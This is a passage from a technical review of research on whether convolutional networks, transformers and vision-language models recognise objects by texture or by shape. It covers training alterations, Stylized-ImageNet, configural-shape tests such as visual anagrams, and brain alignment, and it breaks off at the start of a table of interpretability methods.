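If small filters and pooling made shape hard to learn, convolutional networks should perform poorly when the labels depend on shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape as the label and once with texture. They used style-transfer images, Navon figures, and photographs with added noise, fog or blur, where the kind of damage served as the "texture". They also varied the training data from 5% to 100% of each set.

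The Navon figures give the fairest comparison because the large and small letters come from the same alphabet and a perfect observer could identify both. In the style-transfer images and damaged photographs, one cue might be easier to recover than the other. Both networks learned to name the large letter in the Navon figures at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and fewer passes through the data to learn the large letter.

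Hermann and colleagues conclude that texture bias seems to come from ImageNet training and not from the networks' built-in tendencies. Their experiment refutes the idea that these architectures cannot learn shape. But only one cue predicted the label in each version, so the experiment doesn't settle which cue the networks would learn if both did. Both cues predicted the label in Kayyam's training images, as they do in most photographs of cats. A network could learn shape readily when only shape predicts the label and still learn texture first when both cues do.

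### Crops, blur and noise

Standard ImageNet training crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 8% is a square about 63 pixels wide. A crop that small from a picture of a cat may contain only fur but is still labelled "cat". Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue, so they trained four networks with random crops and again with centre crops.

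| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Centre crops increased shape bias in all four but reduced accuracy on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Photographs in ImageNet are also mostly sharp and well lit, while people have to recognise things in fog and at dusk. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered a random half of the training pictures. Used alone, noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias the most, to 30.7%, followed by colour distortion (25.8%) and blur (25.2%). Rotating the pictures by quarter turns had no effect. The next table shows the results of combining the alterations, with each row adding one to the row above.

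| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| No crops below 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
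| 270 passes instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the ratio did not rise only because texture answers fell. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. These gains required no style transfer or change to the network architecture.

The training objective affected shape bias less than the alterations made to the training pictures did. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels and SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations account for the gain. A network trained to tell which way up a picture was reached 32.3%, perhaps because fur looks much the same in any direction and so helps little with that task. Another label-free method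 that compares altered copies of a photograph lowered the score to 14.4%.

In these comparisons, training without labels didn't remove most of the texture bias. This is evidence against the common explanation that the bias comes mainly from learning to distinguish ImageNet's many dog breeds with similar shapes and different coats. However, the researchers had to train each network's final layers on ImageNet labels before testing it, which could have brought some of the bias back.

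### Removing texture as a clue

Stylized-ImageNet changes the training pictures more drastically, because fur no longer indicates a cat. Geirhos and colleagues made it with a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on those images just by learning one method's quirks. Training on it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

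They also checked whether a network could still manage with small patches. The table gives top-5 accuracy for ResNet-50 and for BagNets.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
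| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNet with the smallest patches lost 60 points on the stylised pictures, while ResNet-50 lost 14. Combining information over longer distances evidently helps with this task, and ResNet-50 can do that despite its small filters and pooling. What ResNet-50 learned from stylised pictures also transferred well to ordinary photographs, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored only 16.4% on stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias of convolutional networks is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

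However, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches had the right label among its top five for almost half of the stylised pictures. Style transfer leaves many local shapes, such as ears and beaks, intact. A network trained on such pictures might therefore prefer shape to texture without using much global shape. Kayyam makes this objection in general terms in the published abstract of *Position*, arguing that evidence for shape bias usually reflects local fragments.

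Kayyam also argues that altering the training data changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the data change. The ResNet-50 that trained on both image sets and then on ImageNet alone had a shape bias of only 20.5%, which would fit this argument. It would also fit the view that training data determines the preference, since the network trained last on ordinary photographs.

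Architecture clearly has some effect. When Hermann and colleagues trained four networks with the same random crops, their shape bias ranged from 11% to 28%, a wider gap than changing the crops produced in any one network. They also tested three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system. The simplest had a shape bias of 14.9%, one with recurrent connections (which feed a layer's output back into it) had 36.7%, and the one that best matched brain data had 20.3%. Kayyam recommends recurrent and feedback connections. The 36.7% result mildly supports that proposal, but it comes from a single network, which still prefers texture.

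The combined alterations moved ResNet-50 by 43 points and Stylized-ImageNet moved it by 59, both considerably more than any of these differences between architectures. However, changes to the pictures and changes to the network can't be measured on a common scale. Repainting more than a million photographs is an extreme intervention, and the convolutional networks compared are fairly similar to each other.

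### A visual upbringing like a child's

Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour, and have trouble detecting faint contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how these abilities change from birth to age 25 and applied the same changes to a network's training pictures. Early in training the pictures are blurred and pale, and a threshold removes components whose contrast is too low for a child of the simulated age to detect. In the main version, each pass through the data represents two months of life.

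A ResNet-50 trained with sharp pictures throughout on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The developmental setting that favoured accuracy raised these to 70% and 65.0%, so the usual trade-off between the two is not inevitable. A compromise setting reached a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the setting that favoured shape reached 90%, close to the human level.

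Most earlier work of this kind had used blur alone. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the development of acuity alone raised shape bias to only 41%, the development of contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 73%, and all three changes together raised it to 85%. Their explanation is that strong contrasts mostly preserve an object's overall structure, while faint ones carry texture. A threshold on contrast can therefore remove the fine variations in a cat's fur without blurring the cat's outline.

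The effect also depended on the order of the changes, not only on how many degraded pictures the network received. When the researchers presented the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network gave fewer shape answers, especially in the middle and later parts of training.

Lu and colleagues chose their three settings after a search comparing shape bias and accuracy, and most of their percentages come from a single trained network, so the exact values are probably slightly inflated. But similar increases appeared on other sets of photographs and in all eight of the further architectures they tried, including vision transformers. This consistency matters more than the 90% figure for identifying causes, because one change to the training pictures had the same effect on quite different designs.

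Networks with a high shape bias still differed in their abilities. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of scenes whose parts form an abstract shape. With the setting that favoured shape, a network trained on ImageNet identified the hidden shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylised pictures.

### Labels from an event camera

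Training can also change the preference while the pictures stay in full colour. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it registers edges more reliably than plain or evenly coloured surfaces. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, took a ResNet-34 that had trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures and used it as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, the student, which received the ordinary photographs. The student learned from the correct labels and from the teacher's predictions for the same picture:

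$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,T^2\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The second term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, after softening both with a factor $T = 3$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the labels have a weight of 0.8 and the teacher's predictions have a weight of $0.2 \times 3^2 = 1.8$. Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph of a tabby a probability of 60% for "cat" and 20% for "fox" because cats and foxes have similar outlines. The student can reproduce this prediction more easily from edges than from fur, since the teacher had little access to the fur.

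On cue-conflict images, the students moved strongly towards shape and came close to human answers. But accuracy fell from 73.9% for the ordinary network to 69.7% for the mixed student, and to 53.5% for the student that learned from the teacher alone. The teacher was right 48.4% of the time. On greyscale versions of the photographs, the mixed student did better than the ordinary network, scoring 64.6% against 62.4%.

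Kihara and colleagues call this a shift of preference and do not claim a strict reduction in reliance on texture, citing Burgert and colleagues' distinction between the two. They also describe what the student learned as edge-based shape. Shuffling image patches hurt the student more than it hurt the ordinary network, which fits that description. But shuffling also creates seams between patches, so the result doesn't show that the student used global shape.

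### Transformers and prompts

Some vision transformers also prefer texture, which is evidence against local filters as the cause, because self-attention connects distant patches from the first layer on. Kayyam's small transformer followed texture, and so did the masked autoencoders, which are also transformers. ViT-22B strongly favoured shape, but it had far more training data. These mixed results are evidence against the assumption in some papers that transformers generally favour shape. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), for example, describes them as inherently prioritising global shape.

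Hermann and colleagues came closest to changing only the convolution operation. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that used self-attention in place of every convolution and was trained in the same way. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, so convolution itself isn't the cause of the texture preference. Short-range connections might still be, because each position could attend only to a 7 × 7 window of neighbours.

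The reliance measurements also support training as the explanation. With modern training, ResNet-50 came within two points of the vision transformer after the finer patch shuffle. Burgert and colleagues report nearly the same result for ConvNeXtV2, which kept 65% of its accuracy. Training thus made much more difference to ResNet-50 than the choice among these three designs. People tolerated the same shuffle better than any of the three networks, so tolerance of moderate shuffling is poor evidence of a texture bias. This weakens Kayyam's argument that transformers are only a partial fix because they tolerate shuffling that makes pictures meaningless to people.

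Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can change their preference without new training. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking these models to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images shifted their answers toward the requested cue, with little effect on accuracy. Neutral questions drew answers similar to those for shape questions, and texture questions changed the answers more. For two of the models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL-Chat, prompts found by automatic search produced more texture answers than the handwritten prompts did.

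The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so both shape and texture must be available to these models, at least in part. Their measured preference therefore depends partly on the question. People's preference depends on it less, since they kept a substantial shape bias even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to go by texture. An ordinary classifier has no prompt, but its labels and last layer, which are fixed, also influence which cue it uses.

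### What a shift towards shape buys

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a preference for shape makes networks more accurate and more robust, meaning less affected by image distortions such as noise or fog. Noise easily corrupts a cat's fur but leaves its outline recognisable. The results for their ResNet-50s are below. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and labels objects in two standard image collections.

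| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection, PASCAL VOC | Detection, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 |

The network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on every kind of distortion except blur, though it had trained on none of them. Training on both stylised and ordinary images reduced the error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of distortion, from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of the 15.

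These gains are real, but they don't increase with shape bias. The network in the last row, which Geirhos and colleagues call Shape-ResNet, has the best accuracy and detection scores, yet its shape bias had fallen back to 20.5%. The network trained only on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 81% but detects objects no better than the ordinary one. So training on stylised pictures did not improve Shape-ResNet by giving it a lasting preference for shape on cue-conflict images.

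Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the link by raising shape bias without using painting styles. They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, first on edge drawings of the photographs, then on both the drawings and the photographs.

They also developed a method called style randomisation, which alters the network's responses during training. For each feature map $X_i$ with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the network substitutes random values:

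$$\hat{X}_i = \hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \hat{\mu}_i$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_i$ lies between 0.1 and 1 and $\hat{\mu}_i$ between −1 and 1. Suppose a filter for wrinkles responds 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If the random values are $\hat{\sigma} = 0.2$ and $\hat{\mu} = 0.3$, the responses become 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1. The network can still tell where the wrinkles are, but the overall strength of the response no longer indicates how wrinkled the picture is. The table counts shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images.

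| Training pictures | Shape answers | Shape answers with style randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 63 | 86 |
| Stylised pictures, then photographs added | 144 | 156 |
| Edge drawings, then photographs added | 155 | 193 |

Training on edge drawings produced slightly more shape answers than training on stylised pictures, but it didn't consistently improve robustness. Stylised pictures improved robustness considerably. Mummadi and colleagues then applied painting styles to edge drawings, so the pictures contained no natural texture. Training on these gave the highest shape bias. Blending them half and half with the original photographs gave the best robustness but a much lower shape bias. They conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles and that shape bias is a by-product.

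The study used a small network and only 20 classes, and training on thin white lines may teach something other than what makes people robust. It is still a strong counterexample to the idea that preferring shape is enough for robustness, because training on edge drawings did not help. In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues kept the filters of a photograph-trained network fixed and adjusted only the scaling constants in its normalisation layers. This increased shape bias considerably on stylised pictures and robustness on damaged ones. They infer that ordinary training produces shape features but gives them little weight, which agrees with the linear probe results.

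*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, which included ordinary recipes, adversarial training and Stylized-ImageNet. The tests used ordinary photographs, damaged photographs, drawings and paintings, and adversarial attacks. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the other tests, networks with adversarial training often showed a different trend from the rest. No single bias predicted performance on every test.

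A texture bias didn't guarantee good results either. On a set of unusually hard photographs, the network with the strongest texture bias (a shape bias of 13%) did 10.4% worse than the best network, whose shape bias was 17%.

Studies that compare different architectures find the opposite correlation. Hermann and colleagues trained 16 networks with the same settings, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found the same correlation in a much larger set of networks, with considerable differences between architecture families.

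Both findings can be true. Suppose training with heavy noise raises an old architecture's shape bias from 20% to 40% and lowers its accuracy from 76% to 72%. In a better architecture, the same change in training raises shape bias from 30% to 50% and lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%. With the same training, the better architecture has both more shape bias and higher accuracy. A correlation across architectures therefore doesn't mean that pushing a given network towards shape will make it more accurate. Gavrikov and Keuper fixed the architecture for this reason, and they report that many previously observed correlations disappeared when they did.

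### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing studies usually change the training of one network or compare networks on one kind of data. To separate the causes, an experiment would have to vary both architecture and training and control how well each cue predicts the label. The cues would also need to be equally easy to identify for a perfect observer with access to every pixel, as in the Navon figures and unlike Kayyam's squares and circles. Adjusting the images until each network could identify both cues equally easily would remove the architectural effect that the experiment was meant to detect.

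Suppose shape matches the label in 90% of the training images, while texture matches it in 50% to 100%, depending on the training set. For each architecture, the researchers would find the texture match rate at which the network gives equal numbers of shape and texture answers on images where the two conflict. A network with no preference would balance at 90%. A convolutional network that balanced at 70% would be favouring texture even when texture matched the label less often than shape. If an MLP and a transformer also balanced at 70%, convolution could not be the reason, but if they balanced at 90%, Kayyam's explanation would have good support.

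The same design could test the two mechanisms by changing the filter size and the amount of pooling one at a time in a single network, with the rest unchanged. Repeating the tests with random crops and with noise would show whether each shifts the balance between shape and texture by the same amount in every architecture. Each combination would need several runs because the differences between architectures may be small.

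A second stage could test the claim that texture bias returns. Researchers would train a convolutional network and a transformer on altered pictures until both had the same shape bias, then continue training them on ordinary photographs and measure shape bias after every pass. If the photographs cause the preference for texture, both networks should drift back towards it at about the same rate. A much faster return in the convolutional network would suggest that its architecture favours texture.

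## Whether any of these networks recognise whole shapes

Training on altered pictures can raise a ResNet-50's shape bias above 80%, but the score does not show how much of the shape the network uses. The network could label a cat with elephant skin "cat" because of one ear and a paw. Psychologists call a shape property configural if it depends on both the parts and their arrangement. A horizontal bar and a vertical bar can form an L, a T or a plus sign, and an observer who registered only the two bars could not tell these shapes apart.

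The same example shows why configural shape is hard to test. The three signs differ at the point where the bars meet, so an observer could identify each one by looking only at that small area. A test of whole-shape recognition has to rule out such shortcuts.

### Silhouettes with one half reversed

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear would end up with its head above its hind legs. Baker and Elder called the results Frankensteins. In Gadget's *Even smartest AI can’t match human eye*, Elder describes them as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places".

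People recognised the Frankensteins less well than the intact silhouettes, while the networks did equally well on both. Jarvers and Neumann (2023) point out in their review, *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, that this held for very different networks, including vision transformers, a recurrent network modelled on the brain, and a ResNet trained on stylised pictures to raise its shape bias.

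Baker and Elder also turned the pictures upside down. This made both people and networks less accurate, but people lost less accuracy on the Frankensteins than on the intact silhouettes, while the networks showed no such difference. That suggests people normally process an upright silhouette as a whole, and lose this advantage when it is inverted or already broken.

The flip fails for symmetrical objects such as vases, which it leaves unchanged. Jarvers and Neumann raise the more general objection of domain shift, because the networks might use global shape in photographs but not in black silhouettes. This objection also applied to the earlier silhouette tests.

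An earlier experiment partly avoids this problem. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, retrained ImageNet networks to distinguish circles from squares, then showed them circles made of small corners and squares made of small half-circles. The networks confused the two shapes. Training on shapes made of more varied elements, such as crosses, corrected these mistakes, but the networks still did not appear to use global shape. They answered almost at random when the elements were short lines pointing in random directions, and they classified fragments of a circle or square the same way as the whole figure. The researchers concluded that the networks relied on whether the contour's orientation stayed constant or changed gradually, which is still a local cue, though at a slightly larger scale.

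Jarvers and Neumann compared networks' internal representations of ordinary photographs with those of silhouettes whose local or global shape they had degraded. Plain convolutional networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, showed no ability to combine shape across the picture. Recurrent networks and residual networks (such as ResNet-50, where connections also carry a layer's input around it) were weakly selective for global shape in their middle layers but lost this selectivity in later ones. The loss fits the probe results, in which shape became harder to read towards the end of the network. It could also explain how a network with some information about global shape can treat a Frankenstein like an intact silhouette.

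### Two animals from the same sixteen tiles

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the object cannot be identified from its parts alone. Each picture is a 4 × 4 grid of square tiles. For example, the same tiles show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

An image generator produces both animals at once. It starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step, as diffusion models do, but it estimates the noise twice. The first estimate uses the current picture $z$ and a caption that asks for a wolf. For the second, the procedure rearranges the tiles, written $\Pi z$, and the caption asks for an elephant. It then moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement and adds the two:

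$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z, t, \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(\Pi z, t, \text{elephant})$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's estimate and $t$ is the step. (The paper's formula has the first caption in both places, apparently a misprint, since both arrangements would then show a wolf.) Removing the combined noise makes the picture slightly more like a wolf in one arrangement and slightly more like an elephant in the other. A curved dark stroke may become part of an ear in one picture and part of a leg in the other. The captions all specify a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so that the surface reveals little about the animal.

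The data set has 72 pairs of pictures from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A network solves a pair only if it names both animals. Let $a_i$ be 1 if it names the first picture of pair $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $b_i$ be the same for the second picture. The configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, b_i$$

Suppose a network is shown four pairs of pictures and misnames one picture in each of two pairs. Its accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, but its score is 2/4, or 50%, because a pair counts only if both pictures are named correctly. A classifier that only added up the evidence from separate tiles would get the same total for both arrangements in a pair, so it would give both the same answer. It could name half of the pictures correctly and still score zero. Random guessing among nine categories would solve one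 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. These are some of their results, with the number of pairs worked out from the percentages:

| Network | Pairs solved, of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, transformer trained on images and text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP, transformer trained on images and text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, transformer trained without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
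| ViT-B/16, transformer trained with labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4 | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 2 | 2.8% |

The best networks scored nearly as well as the people who took the same test. Each person saw a picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose among nine icons. The SigLIP and ViT-B/16 networks in the table are both transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but one solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. So neither self-attention nor ImageNet accuracy is enough for a high score, and Baker and Elder's negative result for transformers may not apply to every transformer.

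It is less clear why DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP scored higher than ResNet-50. All three were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and probably on many more paintings. A network that has trouble recognising a painted wolf will fail the pair whether or not it uses the arrangement of the parts. Testing ResNet-50 on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals, made by the same generator without the second caption, would show how much of its low score comes from the style.

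### Shape bias without whole shapes

Doshi and colleagues compared networks with and without training on stylised pictures, with different strengths of adversarial training, and with different degrees of sparse activity. In each comparison, shape bias rose substantially, but the configural score rose slightly or not at all. The result for stylised pictures agrees with Baker and Elder, whose stylised-trained ResNet was just as insensitive to the flipped halves. The results also support Kayyam's claim that shape bias often reflects local fragments, and they count against the hope that sparse activity leads networks to recognise global shape.

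Across all 86 networks, the configural score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so they share about 41% of their variance. The configural score predicted other abilities better. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with a test of reliance on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. These correlations could arise partly because large networks with a lot of training data do well on most tests.

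Doshi and colleagues also showed that shape bias can rise without any change to the network. They used a version of the cue-conflict images in which the texture covers only the object and the background is blank. Shape bias, adjusted for how well each network recognises shapes, increased consistently and substantially across the 86 networks. The increase was about as large as that from training ordinary networks on stylised pictures.

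This experiment tests the objection about texture in the background and shows that it is correct. Doshi and colleagues describe the masking as leaving the shape intact, but a cleaner outline could account for part of the increase, as with the earlier cut-out textures. Either way, the same trained network can have two quite different shape biases depending on how the experimenter fills in the background.

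### How far apart the parts are

Rearranged tiles form new local patterns along their seams, much as the two bars do where they touch. A network might recognise the elephant from a few such patterns. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking" and offer the BagNets as evidence against it, because a BagNet's windows can straddle a seam, yet the BagNets solved at most four pairs.

The BagNet results rule out only the smallest seam patterns, because the largest BagNet window is about half the width of a 64-pixel tile. A 100-pixel window could cover the point where four tiles meet, which might be enough to show a whole head, but it would still miss most of the animal. The BagNets are also weaker classifiers in general, with ImageNet accuracies between 41% and 61%, so they may fail for other reasons.

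Before testing, Doshi and colleagues cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, removing a 16-pixel strip from every side. Twelve of the 16 tiles touch a side, so a tile can lose a quarter or more of its area in one arrangement and nothing in the other. The networks therefore did not receive exactly the same parts in both pictures, but the BagNets' low scores suggest that this difference provided few clues to the correct answers.

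Transformers allow a more direct test, because distant parts of the picture can affect each other only through self-attention. DINOv2 cuts the picture into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time, so that each patch could draw either only on patches within one or two steps of itself, counting steps across and down, or only on patches further away. An additional list of numbers, used for the final label, could always draw on all the patches.

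DINOv2's configural score fell sharply when the network could attend only to nearby patches, with the largest drop in the middle layers, but barely changed when it could attend only to distant ones. Limiting attention to nearby patches did less damage in the label-trained ViT-B/16. Its score started at only 23.6%, so it had less room to fall, but its internal representation also changed less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for a high score, and that the network's middle layers reinterpret each part in its context.

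The two restrictions are very unequal, though. Only 13 patches are within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so the first condition removes 243 of its 256 connections and the second removes 13. A fairer comparison would leave each patch with 13 distant partners chosen at random. The "long-range" connections can also be fairly short. Two steps are 28 pixels, less than half the width of a tile, so a patch three steps away is often in the same tile. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs to combine information over more than 28 pixels, but not that the information has to come from opposite ends of the animal.

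Comparing representations gives some evidence that doesn't depend on attention. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for 60 pairs of pictures with the same tiles but different animals, 60 with different tiles but the same animal, and 60 with neither in common. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar activations. Just past the middle of the network, the activations for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers sharing all 16 tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles had the most similar activations in every layer.

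So the best transformers keep the information in their later layers, whereas Jarvers and Neumann found that residual networks lose their weak selectivity there. The result for the last layers is less surprising because a final layer has to group pictures by animal to give the right labels. But among the DINOv2 networks, which learned without labels, the configural score also correlated at 0.94 with how strongly the last layer grouped pictures by animal.

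### Outlines filled with crosses

A more recent study is less favourable to the best networks. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a 2026 report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes how Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. The versions included black silhouettes, surfaces without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the versions, and the networks were consistently worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. Networks trained on both images and text were closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the global shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

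In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily. Most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes.

This is compatible with the anagram results. The tiles of an anagram contain painted eyes, legs and fur, and a network can solve the pair by working out how these fit together. A silhouette has no interior parts, so a network has to recognise it from the contour alone. The two tests may also differ in the answers they allow. "Chain mail" and "crossword puzzle" are both ImageNet labels, and either could plausibly describe a surface covered in crosses. Doshi and colleagues let the networks choose only among nine animals, which ruled out such answers. A network whose top label is "chain mail" gives more weight to the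 local pattern, but it might still rank "cat" above the other animals.

Other work also finds a large gap between people and networks on bare contours. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker and colleagues put conflicting textures on objects whose only shape cue was the outer contour. Five strong networks gave the correct shape in 35% of trials on average. People gave it in 87%, although they, unlike the networks, had been told to report the shape.

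### Similarity to the brain

Networks trained to recognise objects are good at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes this match to texture-like representations that people and networks have in common. Many researchers have taken the match as a sign that networks recognise objects in a similar way to people, and so might also recognise whole shapes. The paper rejects this interpretation, pointing out that greater accuracy at recognising objects does not reliably make networks better at predicting neural responses.

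Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who were looking at natural photographs, synthesised textures, or isolated objects. Network features computed from the textures predicted the recordings as accurately as features computed from the original photographs did. But scalp recordings combine activity from large areas of the brain, so they could miss a response to global shape that only some of those areas produce.

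Jagadeesh and Gardner's *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* found something similar in brain regions that respond selectively to categories of objects. Activity in these regions distinguished one category from another, but did not distinguish a photograph of an object from a scrambled version with matching visual features. ImageNet-trained networks were also insensitive to this difference. People see it at once, so it must be encoded either in other parts of the brain or in these regions in a form that the measurements missed.

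A good match with these regions is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises whole shapes. People seem to have a texture-like representation and still recognise whole shapes, so finding one in a network is also poor evidence that the network can't.

### Local shape and texture on the same side

The dispute over whether networks use texture or local shape matters little for configural shape. Rearranging the tiles preserves both the brushwork and the painted eye within a tile, so a network can't use either to tell the wolf from the elephant. Doshi and colleagues call everything that stays in the tiles "local texture", while Burgert and colleagues would count the eye as local shape. These are different labels for the same evidence, and a low configural score is equally compatible with both.

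Local shape and texture do differ when the pieces get smaller. Fur cut into 8-pixel squares and shuffled may still look like fur, but an eye would no longer be recognisable. The rearranged silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised in 2018 had local shape but no natural texture. So a network could rely on one and not the other, and an experiment could show which, at least for fur and eyes. There is no such experiment for the photograph of many bottles side by side, because the local shapes make up the repeated pattern.

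In both cases, networks probably favour fine detail partly because it is plentiful and can be detected early. Quanta Magazine points out that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and that a network's first layers already detect lines and edges. A network can detect an eye or a patch of fur after a few layers, but it needs more layers to compute how the whole animal is arranged.

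### What would show whole-shape recognition

A network that recognises whole shapes should change its answer when the same parts form a different object, which anagrams test, and keep its answer when different parts form the same object, which outlines filled with crosses test. A network that only joined up neighbouring parts could do well on the anagrams and fail on the crosses, while one that responded to the rough distribution of light and dark might do the reverse.

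A convincing experiment would give both tests to the same networks, with the same nine animals as possible answers. It would include ordinary paintings of the animals, to check that each network can recognise the style, and seam-free versions of the crosses at several sizes. It would also need networks trained on the same data as SigLIP or DINOv2 but limited to windows of 64, 100 and 130 pixels, as stronger local controls than the BagNets. If the 100-pixel version solved as many anagrams as the unrestricted network, the high scores would come from recognising local regions rather than whole shapes.

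A network would settle the matter if it named both animals in nearly every pair and also named the outlines filled with crosses, while every version with restricted windows failed. Blocking the exchange of information between tiles, but not within them, should then reduce its configural score to about zero. SigLIP comes closest to meeting the first condition, with 56 of 72 pairs, but most networks have so far failed on the outlines filled with crosses.

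## What the findings allow interpretability researchers to conclude

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. To study a network that labels the elephant-skinned cat "elephant", they can use probes, reconstructions, the tests of preference and reliance, and three other methods. A feature visualisation is an image made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. A saliency map marks the regions of a picture that most influenced the label. In a direct intervention, the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the output.

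| Method | What it can show about a network that decides by texture | Bears on | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
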